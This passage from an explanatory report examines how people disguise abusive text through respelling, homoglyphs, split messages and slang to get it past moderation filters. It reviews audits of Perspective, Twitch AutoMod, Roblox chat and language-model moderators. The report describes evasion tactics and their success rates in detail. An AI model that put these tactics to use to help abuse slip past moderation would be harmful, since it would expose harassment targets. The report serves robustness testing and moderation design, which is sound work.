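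The Intern models' results depended on the font. With the warning and everything altered, changing from a plain font to one with serifs cut their figure for look-alikes from 77% to 63%. When the prompt contained worked examples, a serif font raised the figure for split characters from 61% to 69%. Of the combinations tried on images with everything altered, the warning with the plain font did best on both disguises, at 69% for split characters and 77% for look-alikes.

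### When there is no insult to disguise

Disguise may also matter less than how a message is worded. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on abusive Chinese messages, some of which implied the abuse instead of stating it, such as "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain" (in translation). On average, the detectors missed 59.5% of the ordinary abusive messages, 68.4% of the more indirect ones, and 69.5% of the indirect ones with a disguise added.

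Against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B, disguising indirect abuse with sound-alike characters succeeded 68% of the time, putting characters in the wrong order 65%, mixing traditional characters into simplified text 65%, and using emoji 64%. The same four models missed 64% of the indirect messages with no disguise, so only the sound-alikes made a noticeable difference. Disguise adds little to these messages because they contain no insulting word to hide. The result does not show that disguise adds little to direct insults such as "you idiot".

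Disguise also had a drawback for the sender, since it made the messages read less naturally. Annotators' average rating for naturalness fell from 4.2 to 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Commercial moderation services from Tencent and Baidu missed over 91% of the disguised indirect messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 69% and 68%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, both developed in China, missed 42% and 47%. These figures cover only abusive messages, so a detector that also flags many harmless ones could still score well. Extra training helps language models with this task, as it does smaller filters, and training on KOTOX also helped them restore Korean spelling. Qwen3-8B averaged 92.0% accuracy on five public Chinese test sets after training on the team's indirect messages, compared with 90.8% after training on a mixture of public data.

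### Why small classifiers still go first

Large models can read "idi0t" and often much heavier disguises, but cost is the first obstacle to running one on every post. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) calls the cost and delay of frontier models impractical for the billions of posts that large platforms handle. It found that a cheaper model, of the kind that Mazzoni and Failla tested, was competitive in accuracy with 14 frontier models at between a tenth and a thousandth of the cost.

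Delay is another obstacle to using large language models as moderators. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small moderation model, points out that a filter has to run on every item, so it must either be very fast, which limits its accuracy, or act after the message is posted, which limits how much harm it can prevent. Removing a message a minute later does little for a harassed person who has already read it, and live chat on a service such as Twitch leaves even less time. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of messages that break several rules at once, concludes that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic and that the strongest models may be too slow and expensive for real-time use.

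Smaller models are cheaper to run, but they handle disguised text worse. In the mathematics test above, the smaller Qwen model failed under noise that DeepSeek's reasoning model mostly handled. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that after twelve rounds of automatic rewriting, 62.5% of abusive Chinese messages got past leading models on average, and 95.3% got past small ones.

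The usual compromise is to have a small classifier check every message and pass only some to the large model. If the large model uses 100 units of compute per message and the small classifier uses 1, running the large model on a million messages takes 100 million units. Running the small classifier on all of them and the large model on 5% takes 6 million, and raising that share to 20% takes 21 million, about a fifth of the compute needed to run the large model on everything.

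This setup depends on how the small classifier chooses which messages to pass on. A common rule is to pass on those it is unsure about, but disguised insults can easily get past this rule. The word-based classifier described earlier scored "you idi0t" at 0.18, meaning it was 82% sure that the message was harmless. If the rule lets software settle any case in which it is at least 80% confident, the message would go through without a closer look.

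A platform could instead send messages to the large model because they are strangely spelled, for instance when a normaliser changes them or a word breaks into unusually many fragments. Wang's team warn against treating odd-looking text as a sign of harm. Using it only to choose which messages the large model reads avoids most of that problem, because a harmless message in dialect would take a little computing time but would not affect its writer if the model reads it correctly.

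## Testing deployed filters with disguised abuse

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked filters they had built or trained themselves. Outsiders testing a company's filter can send it messages and record the results, but they rarely know what data it was trained on or when the company last changed it. How much they learn therefore depends on which messages they send.

### Building a robustness test

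A good test uses matched pairs, each with the same message in plain and disguised spelling. If a filter flags "you absolute idiot" but passes "you absolute id1ot", the spelling must be the cause, because nothing else changed. Comparing a batch of plain abuse with a different batch of disguised abuse gives weaker evidence, because the second batch may be milder.

People then need to confirm that the disguised messages are still abusive. They should not see the original first, because someone who has just read "idiot" can recognise it even in a badly scrambled spelling. The raters in Kurita's study never saw both forms of a message. Le and colleagues showed people the original when asking them to compare two disguises. They offered a "cannot decide" option and required crowd workers to spend at least 30 seconds on each question. This design can rank the two disguises, but a reader who hadn't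 seen the original might understand neither.

A test also needs harmless messages with odd spelling, such as "gr8 goal" or "sooo tired". Take two made-up filters and give each 200 abusive and 200 harmless messages, in both spellings:

| | Abuse caught, plain | Abuse caught, disguised | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | 170 | 90 | 10 | 12 |
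| Filter B | 170 | 165 | 10 | 150 |

Disguising abuse barely lowers filter B's detection rate, because the filter has learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. The last column shows that it also flags three quarters of the harmless messages that contain odd spelling.

Finally, the test should include some disguises that the developer has not seen. A developer who knows which disguises a test contains can train the filter on them, and a high score is then weak evidence that the filter will catch new ones. Public tests become less useful over time for this reason.

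### HateCheck's spelling tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* using functional testing, a method from software engineering. They wrote a small separate test for each thing a hate-speech filter should be able to do, instead of computing one score over a large set of messages. To choose what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then narrowed 59 candidate abilities to 29.

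Eighteen of the tests contain hateful messages, and the other eleven contain harmless messages that closely resemble them, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". The team generated most messages from templates by filling in the names of seven groups. Five trained annotators labelled each message. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the message and all others from its template, which left 3,728 messages.

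Five of the tests, totalling 760 messages, cover spelling. The team ran them on two BERT filters trained on different collections of tweets, on Google's Perspective in December 2020, and on SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, in January 2021. The table gives the percentage of hateful messages each filter caught. The last two rows combine the tests, weighted by size.

| Messages | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
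| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped letters | 70 | 59 | 89 | 11 |
| Missing letters | 59 | 48 | 74 | 0 |
| Missing spaces | 68 | 51 | 80 | 14 |
| Spaces between letters | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Leetspeak | 48 | 44 | 68 | 16 |
| All five spelling tests | 57 | 47 | 76 | 13 |
| The 13 other hateful tests | 83 | 73 | 95 | 7 |

Three of the four filters did much worse on the respelled messages. SiftNinja did slightly better on them, but only because it missed nearly every message in either spelling. Reporting only the change caused by disguise would have made it look like the most robust of the four.

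All 760 respelled messages in HateCheck are hateful, so a filter that flagged every strange spelling would score 100% on them. Perspective's lead may partly come from a tendency to flag messages in general, since it got only 48% of the harmless messages right. Of those that negate a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die", it got under 4% right.

The suite is also an imperfect test of harassment filters. Röttger's team define hate as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, so "You make me sick", said to nobody in particular, counts as non-hateful. A harassment filter that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. The team warn that a good result rules out one weakness but doesn't show that a filter is strong in general.

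### Newer systems on the same messages

Researchers have run the English suite on newer models. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten other languages, with spelling tests adapted for Arabic and Mandarin, where tricks that rely on the Latin alphabet don't work.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open language models on the English messages, giving them various definitions of hate speech. Averaged over the definitions, Llama 3 got 6% of the leetspeak messages wrong and 8% of those with spaces between letters. Flan-T5 got 22% and 25% wrong. Mistral got 27% and 33% wrong, doing no better on spaced letters than Perspective had in 2020. Like Perspective, Llama 3 also tended to flag messages that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, wrongly flagging 94% of them.

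*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports the most recent run, from October 2026. It scores each system by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on hateful and harmless messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Jev, a cheaper commercial model that only chooses among listed answers, scored 0.960.

They published no separate figures for spelling, but even if all of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes were missed hateful messages with altered spelling, its overall score of 0.976 would mean it missed about 80 of the 760, or 11%. Perspective missed 24% of them in 2020. So the best current models have largely dealt with these five disguises, at least in short English sentences. However, the messages have been public for years and may have been in the newer models' training data.

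High scores on hand-written tests also don't transfer well to ordinary comments. The same GPT-6 Sol scored 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Part of that gap arises because annotators disagree far more about real comments than about sentences written to have one clear label.

### Google's Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Outsiders have tested Perspective with disguised abuse more often than almost any other filter, partly because anyone with access could get a score from it. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took nine abusive sentences from Perspective's own demonstration website and altered one to three words in each. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues retested the same nine pairs of original and altered sentences, then tried their own attack, deleting every space and adding the word "love".

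| Altered words | Plain, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Plain, 2018 | Altered, 2018 | No spaces plus "love", 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
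| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Perspective's average score for the altered sentences rose from 0.14 to 0.72 in about a year. It had recovered almost completely on sentences with doubled or swapped letters, but less well on those with dots, one of which still scored only 0.38. The test used just nine sentences, which had been public all that time, so it can't show whether Google had made the system more robust in general or had trained it on very similar examples.

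The "love" attack, the unfamiliar one, lowered the scores of all nine sentences below 0.40, the top of the range that Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic. Eight of the nine scored 0.35 or 0.37, although the sentences have little in common. This is roughly what one would expect if Perspective recognised "love" and treated everything else as the same unreadable string. Gröndahl's team relied on their own judgement that readers could still make out the insult.

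Both teams also found false positives. In 2017, adding "not" to the nine sentences barely lowered their scores, and "you're not an idiot" still scored 0.73. In 2018, "I love you" scored 0.02, but adding a swear word for emphasis raised the score to 0.77.

Kahu and Ahuja report much larger numbers in *All You Need is "Leet"*. The paper appeared in 2025, but its references list web pages as last visited in 2019, so the tests are probably about that old. They took 20,705 hateful tweets from 2014 and 2015 and counted a tweet as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.66 or more. To choose which word to alter, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far the score fell. What they call leetspeak mostly replaces letters with homoglyphs from other alphabets, and the table uses that term.

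| Change | Tweets that left the toxic class | Same, plus tweets with no score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped letters | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Invisible characters | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Homoglyphs in three words | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Underscores instead of spaces | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Spaces deleted | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| Invisible characters and homoglyphs | 49.7% | 83.6% |
| Underscores and homoglyphs | 79.8% | 86.8% |

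The headline success rate of 86.8% includes seven percentage points from tweets that Perspective did not score. For invisible characters combined with homoglyphs, unscored tweets account for 34 points, so a platform that sent them to a moderator would have stopped much of that attack. A tweet whose score fell from 0.70 to 0.60 also counts as a successful attack, though many platforms would still want someone to look at it. But the percentages are shares of all the tweets, including those that Perspective had never scored as toxic, so the success rate must have been higher among tweets it had originally caught.

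Kahu and Ahuja did only a limited check that the altered sentences kept their meaning. They showed some of them to their classmates during a project presentation, and the class agreed that all of those were still hateful.

Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments for their 2022 paper on spellings collected from real comments. They report that precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a program replaced a quarter of the words with human respellings, and to 0.82 when it replaced half. Since every comment was toxic, precision in the usual sense could not have fallen, so these figures are probably recall, the share of the comments that Perspective still recognised as toxic.

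The mixed attack by Le's team, which adds TextBugger's spellings to the human-written ones, cut the figure to 0.12. The team also got past Perspective with disguised spellings they had developed against their own BERT filter. A determined evader could do the same without querying Perspective until the end.

These results can't establish a trend, because the researchers used different scores (general toxicity in most tests, "identity attack" in HateCheck) and different cut-offs (0.40, 0.50 and 0.66), and couldn't tell which version of the model they were testing. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors but couldn't establish whether Google had changed Perspective's model in between. Their clearest comparison of two versions is of OpenAI's moderation service, whose newer model resisted adversarial hate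 campaigns only slightly better than its predecessor.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will switch it off at the end of the month, and nobody will be able to rerun these tests on it after that. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another service.

### Twitch's AutoMod

Perspective only supplies a score, and its customers decide what to do with it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, a filter on the live-streaming site Twitch that itself holds suspect chat messages for a human moderator. Each streamer can switch AutoMod on and set its strength from 0 to 4 for each category of content.

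The team opened channels whose chat nobody else could see. One program posted messages, another recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back. From December 2024 to January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, including over 107,000 comments from four existing collections of hateful and harmless text.

Some messages turned up in neither record. Most of these contained certain slurs, so the team suspect that Twitch removes such messages before AutoMod runs, and counted them as blocked. Even with these included and every discrimination filter at maximum, Twitch stopped only 22% of the hateful messages, and it flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Seven language models that the team prompted with Twitch's guidelines caught more of the hateful messages.

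AutoMod relied heavily on slurs. The team took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Disguised spelling should easily get past a filter that depends so much on single words, and the next experiment tested this. For each of 50 offensive words and phrases, GPT-4o wrote one sentence with plain spelling and six with different disguises. Here, "idiot" stands in for the audit's stronger language.

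| Disguise | Illustration | Messages blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | idiot | 100% |
| Respelled, same sound | idiiot | 42% |
| Added space | idi ot | 22% |
| Added punctuation | idi.ot | 20% |
| Several methods together | id.i ot | 14% |
| Masked letters | i***t | 4% |
| Letters reversed | toidi | 0% |

With 50 messages per row, a measured rate of 22% is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 35%, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable. The drop from 100% is far too large to be due to chance. However, the paired messages may differ in more than spelling, because GPT-4o wrote a set of sentences for each phrase. The audit also didn't check whether people could read the disguised words. Few people would recognise "toidi" at a glance, so the 0% in the last row may not matter much.

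For certain very common slurs, AutoMod caught every disguise except reversal. Twitch has evidently put more work into the worst words, though the audit can't show whether it used a longer list or better training.

To measure false positives, the team had GPT-4o write positive or educational sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms in an empowering context when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at the middle setting, "Some", and 98.5% at maximum. On a separate collection of implicitly hateful messages, raising the setting from "Some" to maximum increased the share caught only from 6.3% to 6.4%.

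The audit included no harmless messages with odd spelling (the last column of the made-up table above), so it doesn't show whether a stricter AutoMod would start flagging messages for typos.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. Shukla and colleagues describe its findings as almost identical to their own on Twitch, with the services missing implied hate while blocking educational messages and replies that oppose hate.

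### Disguise in real traffic

None of these tests can measure how much real abuse is disguised, because the researchers chose the proportion themselves. It matters a great deal for the result. If s is the share of abusive messages in disguise, then

overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on plain abuse + s × recall on disguised abuse

In the disguise experiment, AutoMod caught all the plain insults on its list and 20% of the dotted ones. A filter with those rates would catch 96% of insults overall if 5% were dotted, and 60% if half were. Researchers studying Weibo fans found sound-alike or look-alike characters in about 5% of toxic passages, but they looked at one community on one Chinese platform, and only at posts the platform had left up.

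Random samples of real posts would help show how common disguised abuse is. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers labelled representative samples in several languages and ran Perspective, GPT-5.1 and widely downloaded open classifiers on them, with no extra training. Someone could count the disguised messages in samples like these, but the count would miss any that a platform had blocked before they were posted. It would also go out of date as soon as a filter changed, since senders have more reason to disguise a word once the plain spelling stops working.

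The tests also cover only the text of messages, while a platform can act on much more. Hosseini's team suggested temporarily blocking any user whose messages fail the filter several times, which would make trial and error harder. AutoMod seems to judge each message alone, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the auditors mixed harmless messages in between. But streamers can add their own word lists, human moderators can remove what AutoMod passes, and Twitch also monitors accounts. It banned the auditors' bots so often, apparently on suspicion of fraud, that the team had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the study.

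## How users change tactics when a filter learns their spellings

An audit tests a filter on a fixed set of messages, but real senders see what happened to their last message and change the next one. For example, a player in a game chat types "idiot", and the chat shows a row of hash signs. The player tries "idi0t", which appears. Other players copy it, and when the developers later update the filter to catch that spelling, the player moves on to another. Because the chat shows successful spellings in full and failed ones only as hash signs, other players can copy only the ones that work.

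Developers can eventually deal with a particular spelling, as Google did with "idiiot" in Perspective, but a sender needs only seconds to find a replacement. Suppose a filter stops 70% of disguised spellings. A sender then has a 30% chance of getting a message through with one spelling, a 66% chance with three (1 − 0.7³) and an 83% chance with five. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the sender's chances, because a filter that catches one dotted spelling will probably catch others. Still, an audit that sends each disguised message only once understates how often a persistent sender gets through.

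### What a blocked message tells the sender

When a filter replaces text with hash signs, the sender knows at once that something was blocked, and often which word caused it. If the filter blocks out a whole phrase, the sender has to guess which part was responsible. If the platform hides a message without notice, the sender finds out only by checking from another account or noticing that nobody replies. That slows down abusers, but it also leaves innocent people unable to rephrase the message or complain.

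In March 2026, Roblox (2026) announced that it would replace hash signs with rewritten text. In an example from Dataconomy, "Hurry TF up!" becomes "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat sees a notice that the message has changed. The company also upgraded its filter to detect more leetspeak. According to Notebookcheck, Roblox at first rewrote messages only in chats between players whose ages it had checked.

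A rewritten message shows the sender which word triggered the filter at least as clearly as hash signs do, so it probably won't slow down anyone determined to insult someone. It should help with everyone else, because readers have no masked word to guess and a player who swore out of impatience has no reason to retype the message. There seem to be no published measurements yet of how often players retry when a filter rewrites their messages or when it uses hash signs.

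### What blocked players did next on Roblox

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, the May 2026 study quoted earlier, followed individual players after the filter had blocked their messages. Roblox gives outsiders no access to its chat logs, so the researchers recorded their own screens in public sessions of four popular games in 2024 and 2025. They then used text-recognition software to extract about two million messages from 105,214 players.

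The recordings show only the text the filter let through, with hash signs in place of what it blocked. The software often misread these signs as a run of the letter H or the digit 4, so the researchers wrote a scoring rule to separate real blocks from players typing "AHHHH". They found blocked-out text in 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total. They then took players with at least seven blocked messages and read everything that 94 of them had typed, 12,612 messages. They stopped there because further players showed no new tactics.

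They sorted what they saw into six tactics. The illustrations here are made up.

| Tactic | Illustration | What a filter needs to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting a message | "you", then "idi", then "ot" | Several messages read together |
| Rewording | "nobody here is as dim as you" | The meaning of the sentence |
| Altered spelling | "ideeot" | A comparison of letters or sounds |
| Code word | "you absolute i" | Context, or an up-to-date list |
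| Leetspeak | "idi0t" | The usual substitutions, reversed |
| Probing | Several of these in a row until one appears | A record of the sender's attempts |

Most of the defences in the earlier sections deal only with altered spelling and leetspeak. The researchers saw splitting most often, though they give no rates for any tactic. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up after being blocked once or twice. A small number of players sent most of the blocked messages, so the sample represents persistent offenders reasonably well but ordinary players poorly.

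Splitting an insult across messages can get it past the letter-sequence filter described earlier. The filter scores "you" at 0.18, "idi" at 0.31 and "ot" at 0.20, all well below a threshold of 0.5. If the software joins the three messages into "you idi ot", the score is 0.57 and the filter catches the insult. But by then the first two messages are already on the screen, and the filter can withhold only the last. Joining messages also creates accidental matches, as deleting spaces does.

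The researchers recommend pattern rules and approximate matching for respelled words, which would leave language models free for more serious cases such as adults grooming children. They also want Roblox to judge conversations instead of single messages. They tested this by giving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b conversations of 50 messages each. On a hand-labelled set of 2,000, it found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe. These results suggest that the model is good enough to choose what a moderator reads, but not ready to run unsupervised. Because of the cost, the researchers suggest checking conversations only for players whom the filter has already blocked many times.

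### Spelling variants after a ban on Instagram

The Roblox recordings can't show what the players would have typed without a filter. An older case gives better evidence on this, although it concerns eating disorders, not harassment. In 2012 Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags that promoted anorexia and bulimia, but people could still post them.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied the tags that people used in place of 17 that Instagram had restricted. According to Georgia Tech's summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), use of the restricted tags fell, but people made hundreds of near-copies of them, an average of 40 each and 107 for one tag.

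*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up on the same data, compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted these tags. After the ban, the share of Instagram posts with a respelled tag rose by 13 percentage points. On Twitter it changed by about 3 points, which could be chance. The Twitter sample was small (4,043 tweets) and the two sites had different users, but the comparison is good evidence that the ban caused most of the respelling.

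The researchers also used edit distance to measure how far each variant had moved from the original tag.

| Edits from the original tag | Different variants | Share of posts containing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Over the two and a half years after the ban, the distant variants became much more common while the one-edit variants did not, so the community seems to have drifted steadily away from normal spelling. But the number of edits doesn't always show how disguised a word is. The most common one-edit variants include "bulimic" and the plural "eatingdisorders", which are ordinary words, not disguises. The most common three-edit variants include a banned tag with "123" on the end. A reader would recognise it immediately, and a filter that looks for banned words inside longer strings would catch it.

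Newcomers did most to spread the distant spellings. Members in their first ten weeks used them more than established members did, and individuals tended to return to standard spellings the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which cannot be told apart from the data. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Or they may have been people Instagram had banned, returning with new accounts. If so, the apparent beginners were the most experienced evaders, and a platform that judged accounts by their age would mistake them for new users.

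Georgia Tech also claimed, in the title of its summary, that the ban made things worse, because posts with the new tags drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. This overstates the evidence. When Stewart and colleagues allowed for differences between members, likes rose only slightly with each edit and comments did not rise at all. Most of the gap probably reflects who was using the new tags. Instead of a ban, Chancellor suggests leaving such tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the results page. This makes sense for people who are themselves at risk, but it would not help the target of an insult.

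Users can't keep altering a word's spelling indefinitely if they want to be understood. Fillies and colleagues define a threshold at which most readers can no longer follow a disguised message, and argue that it is higher in communities with shared references. They tested this only with language models standing in for readers. People who share a hashtag can learn its odd spellings together, but someone insulting a stranger can alter a word less, because the stranger has to understand it the first time.

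### Slang on Weibo and Reddit

Senders can also replace a word instead of respelling it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Lexical laundering* (2026) follows antisemitic slang from the forum 4chan into mainstream feeds and concludes that new terms, many of which look harmless at first, appear faster than blocklists can catch them.

For *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, a September 2026 study of romance-game fans, researchers collected 620,045 posts from Weibo and Reddit and used language models to pick out the toxic ones and explain why they were toxic. They counted any word that appeared in both a post and its explanation as a toxic term, which gave 4,013 different terms in Chinese and 606 in English.

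| How the term varied | Weibo | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Sound-alike or look-alike substitution | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

A defence that works on letters, shapes or sounds targets the third row, which covers about one in eight of the varied terms on Weibo and two terms on Reddit. A lookup table that expands common abbreviations could raise the Weibo figure to nearly three in ten. The rest is slang and emoji. For example, "Dog-Paper Games", a Weibo nickname for a games company, contains no misspelling for a normaliser to correct.

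These figures probably understate substitution. They cover only posts that the model recognised as toxic, and it missed about a fifth of the toxic Weibo posts in a hand-labelled sample, often because of sound-alike characters or abbreviated swearing. They also count each term once, however often people used it. Slang is not always a disguise, though, because fans also use it among themselves, and the researchers say that its presence doesn't establish a motive. All the figures come from one kind of fan community, and the higher ones come from one language. Players of a shooting game, or people harassing a politician, may behave differently.

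On Weibo, 16,700 of the 24,311 toxic posts used at least one of these variations. Those posts averaged 26.8 comments, compared with 8.4 for toxic posts that used none. The researchers suggest that varied posts may escape measures that make toxic posts less visible. But fan quarrels attract both slang and comments, and a longer post has more chances to include a slang term and gives people more to reply to. A few very popular posts could also raise the average. The study didn't test these explanations against one another, so the gap doesn't show that disguising a given post would have brought it more attention.

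The paper proposes a weekly routine for keeping up with new terms. Software extracts words that have suddenly become common in a community, a language model judges whether they are abusive in context, and a person reviews the candidates. This is a sensible way to shorten the time developers take to respond, but the researchers have not yet tested it.

### People who disguise words without abusing anyone

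Many people disguise words because they expect a filter to treat them unfairly. TikTok users write "seggs" when they discuss sex and "unalive" when they discuss suicide. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), citing work by Steen and colleagues, gives "leg booty community" as a stand-in for "LGBT community", an ordinary description that nobody should need to hide.

Such users have some reason for caution, since Twitch has blocked supportive messages. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed language (former slurs that members of a group now use among themselves) and describes how moderation systems often flag these words as abuse. It also challenges the assumption that everyone in a marginalised community interprets them in the same way, so a filter could not apply one rule even if it could identify the speaker.

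People who quote abuse they have received are in a similar position. Under the labelling guidelines for the Weibo and Reddit posts, a post is harmless if it names a slur to object to it or tells others to stop insulting players. A word-based filter can't distinguish such posts from abuse, so someone reporting an insult may have to write "id*ot", just as a harasser would, to get the report past the filter.

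In one of the Roblox study's examples of evasion, the filter replaced a player's entire message with hash signs, and the player then typed, across several lines, that they wanted to die. The player may have been exaggerating about a game or may have needed help. Either way, this was not harassment, and a filter that blocked the second attempt more thoroughly would only have made it harder for anyone to notice.

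### Whether odd spelling should count against a message

A filter that blocked every odd spelling could stop far more harmless messages than abusive ones. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 messages are abusive, that a fifth of those contain a disguised word, and that 3% of the harmless messages contain a typing error or a playful spelling. The filter would stop 200 abusive messages and 2,970 harmless ones, about fifteen for each abusive one. The harmless messages would include some from dialect writers, people with dyslexia, people writing in a second language, and people who disguise words for the reasons above.

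Blocking disguised spellings is likely to push abusers towards slang and code words, which are spelled normally. The people still using odd spellings would then mostly be those who can't easily change how they write.

The case for a stricter rule is strongest in children's chat. The Roblox researchers found players pressing others, some of them apparently young children, for personal details, and missing such a message may do far more harm than delaying a joke. Players also lose little by having to retype a line about a game. But the rule would be less accurate here because many Roblox players are still learning to write. If 10% of harmless messages contained odd spellings, the filter in the example would block about fifty of them for every abusive one.

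A narrower rule would count odd spelling against a player only when the filter has just blocked that player and the new spelling resembles the blocked word. If a player types "idiot", sees hash signs and sends "idi0t" five seconds later, a typing error is unlikely. Even this rule would sometimes be wrong about the motive, because Roblox's filter also blocks personal information. One player in the study reordered a sentence after the filter had blocked a first name, apparently the player's own. The filter may be right to block that second attempt too, for a child's safety, but the platform shouldn't record it as abuse.
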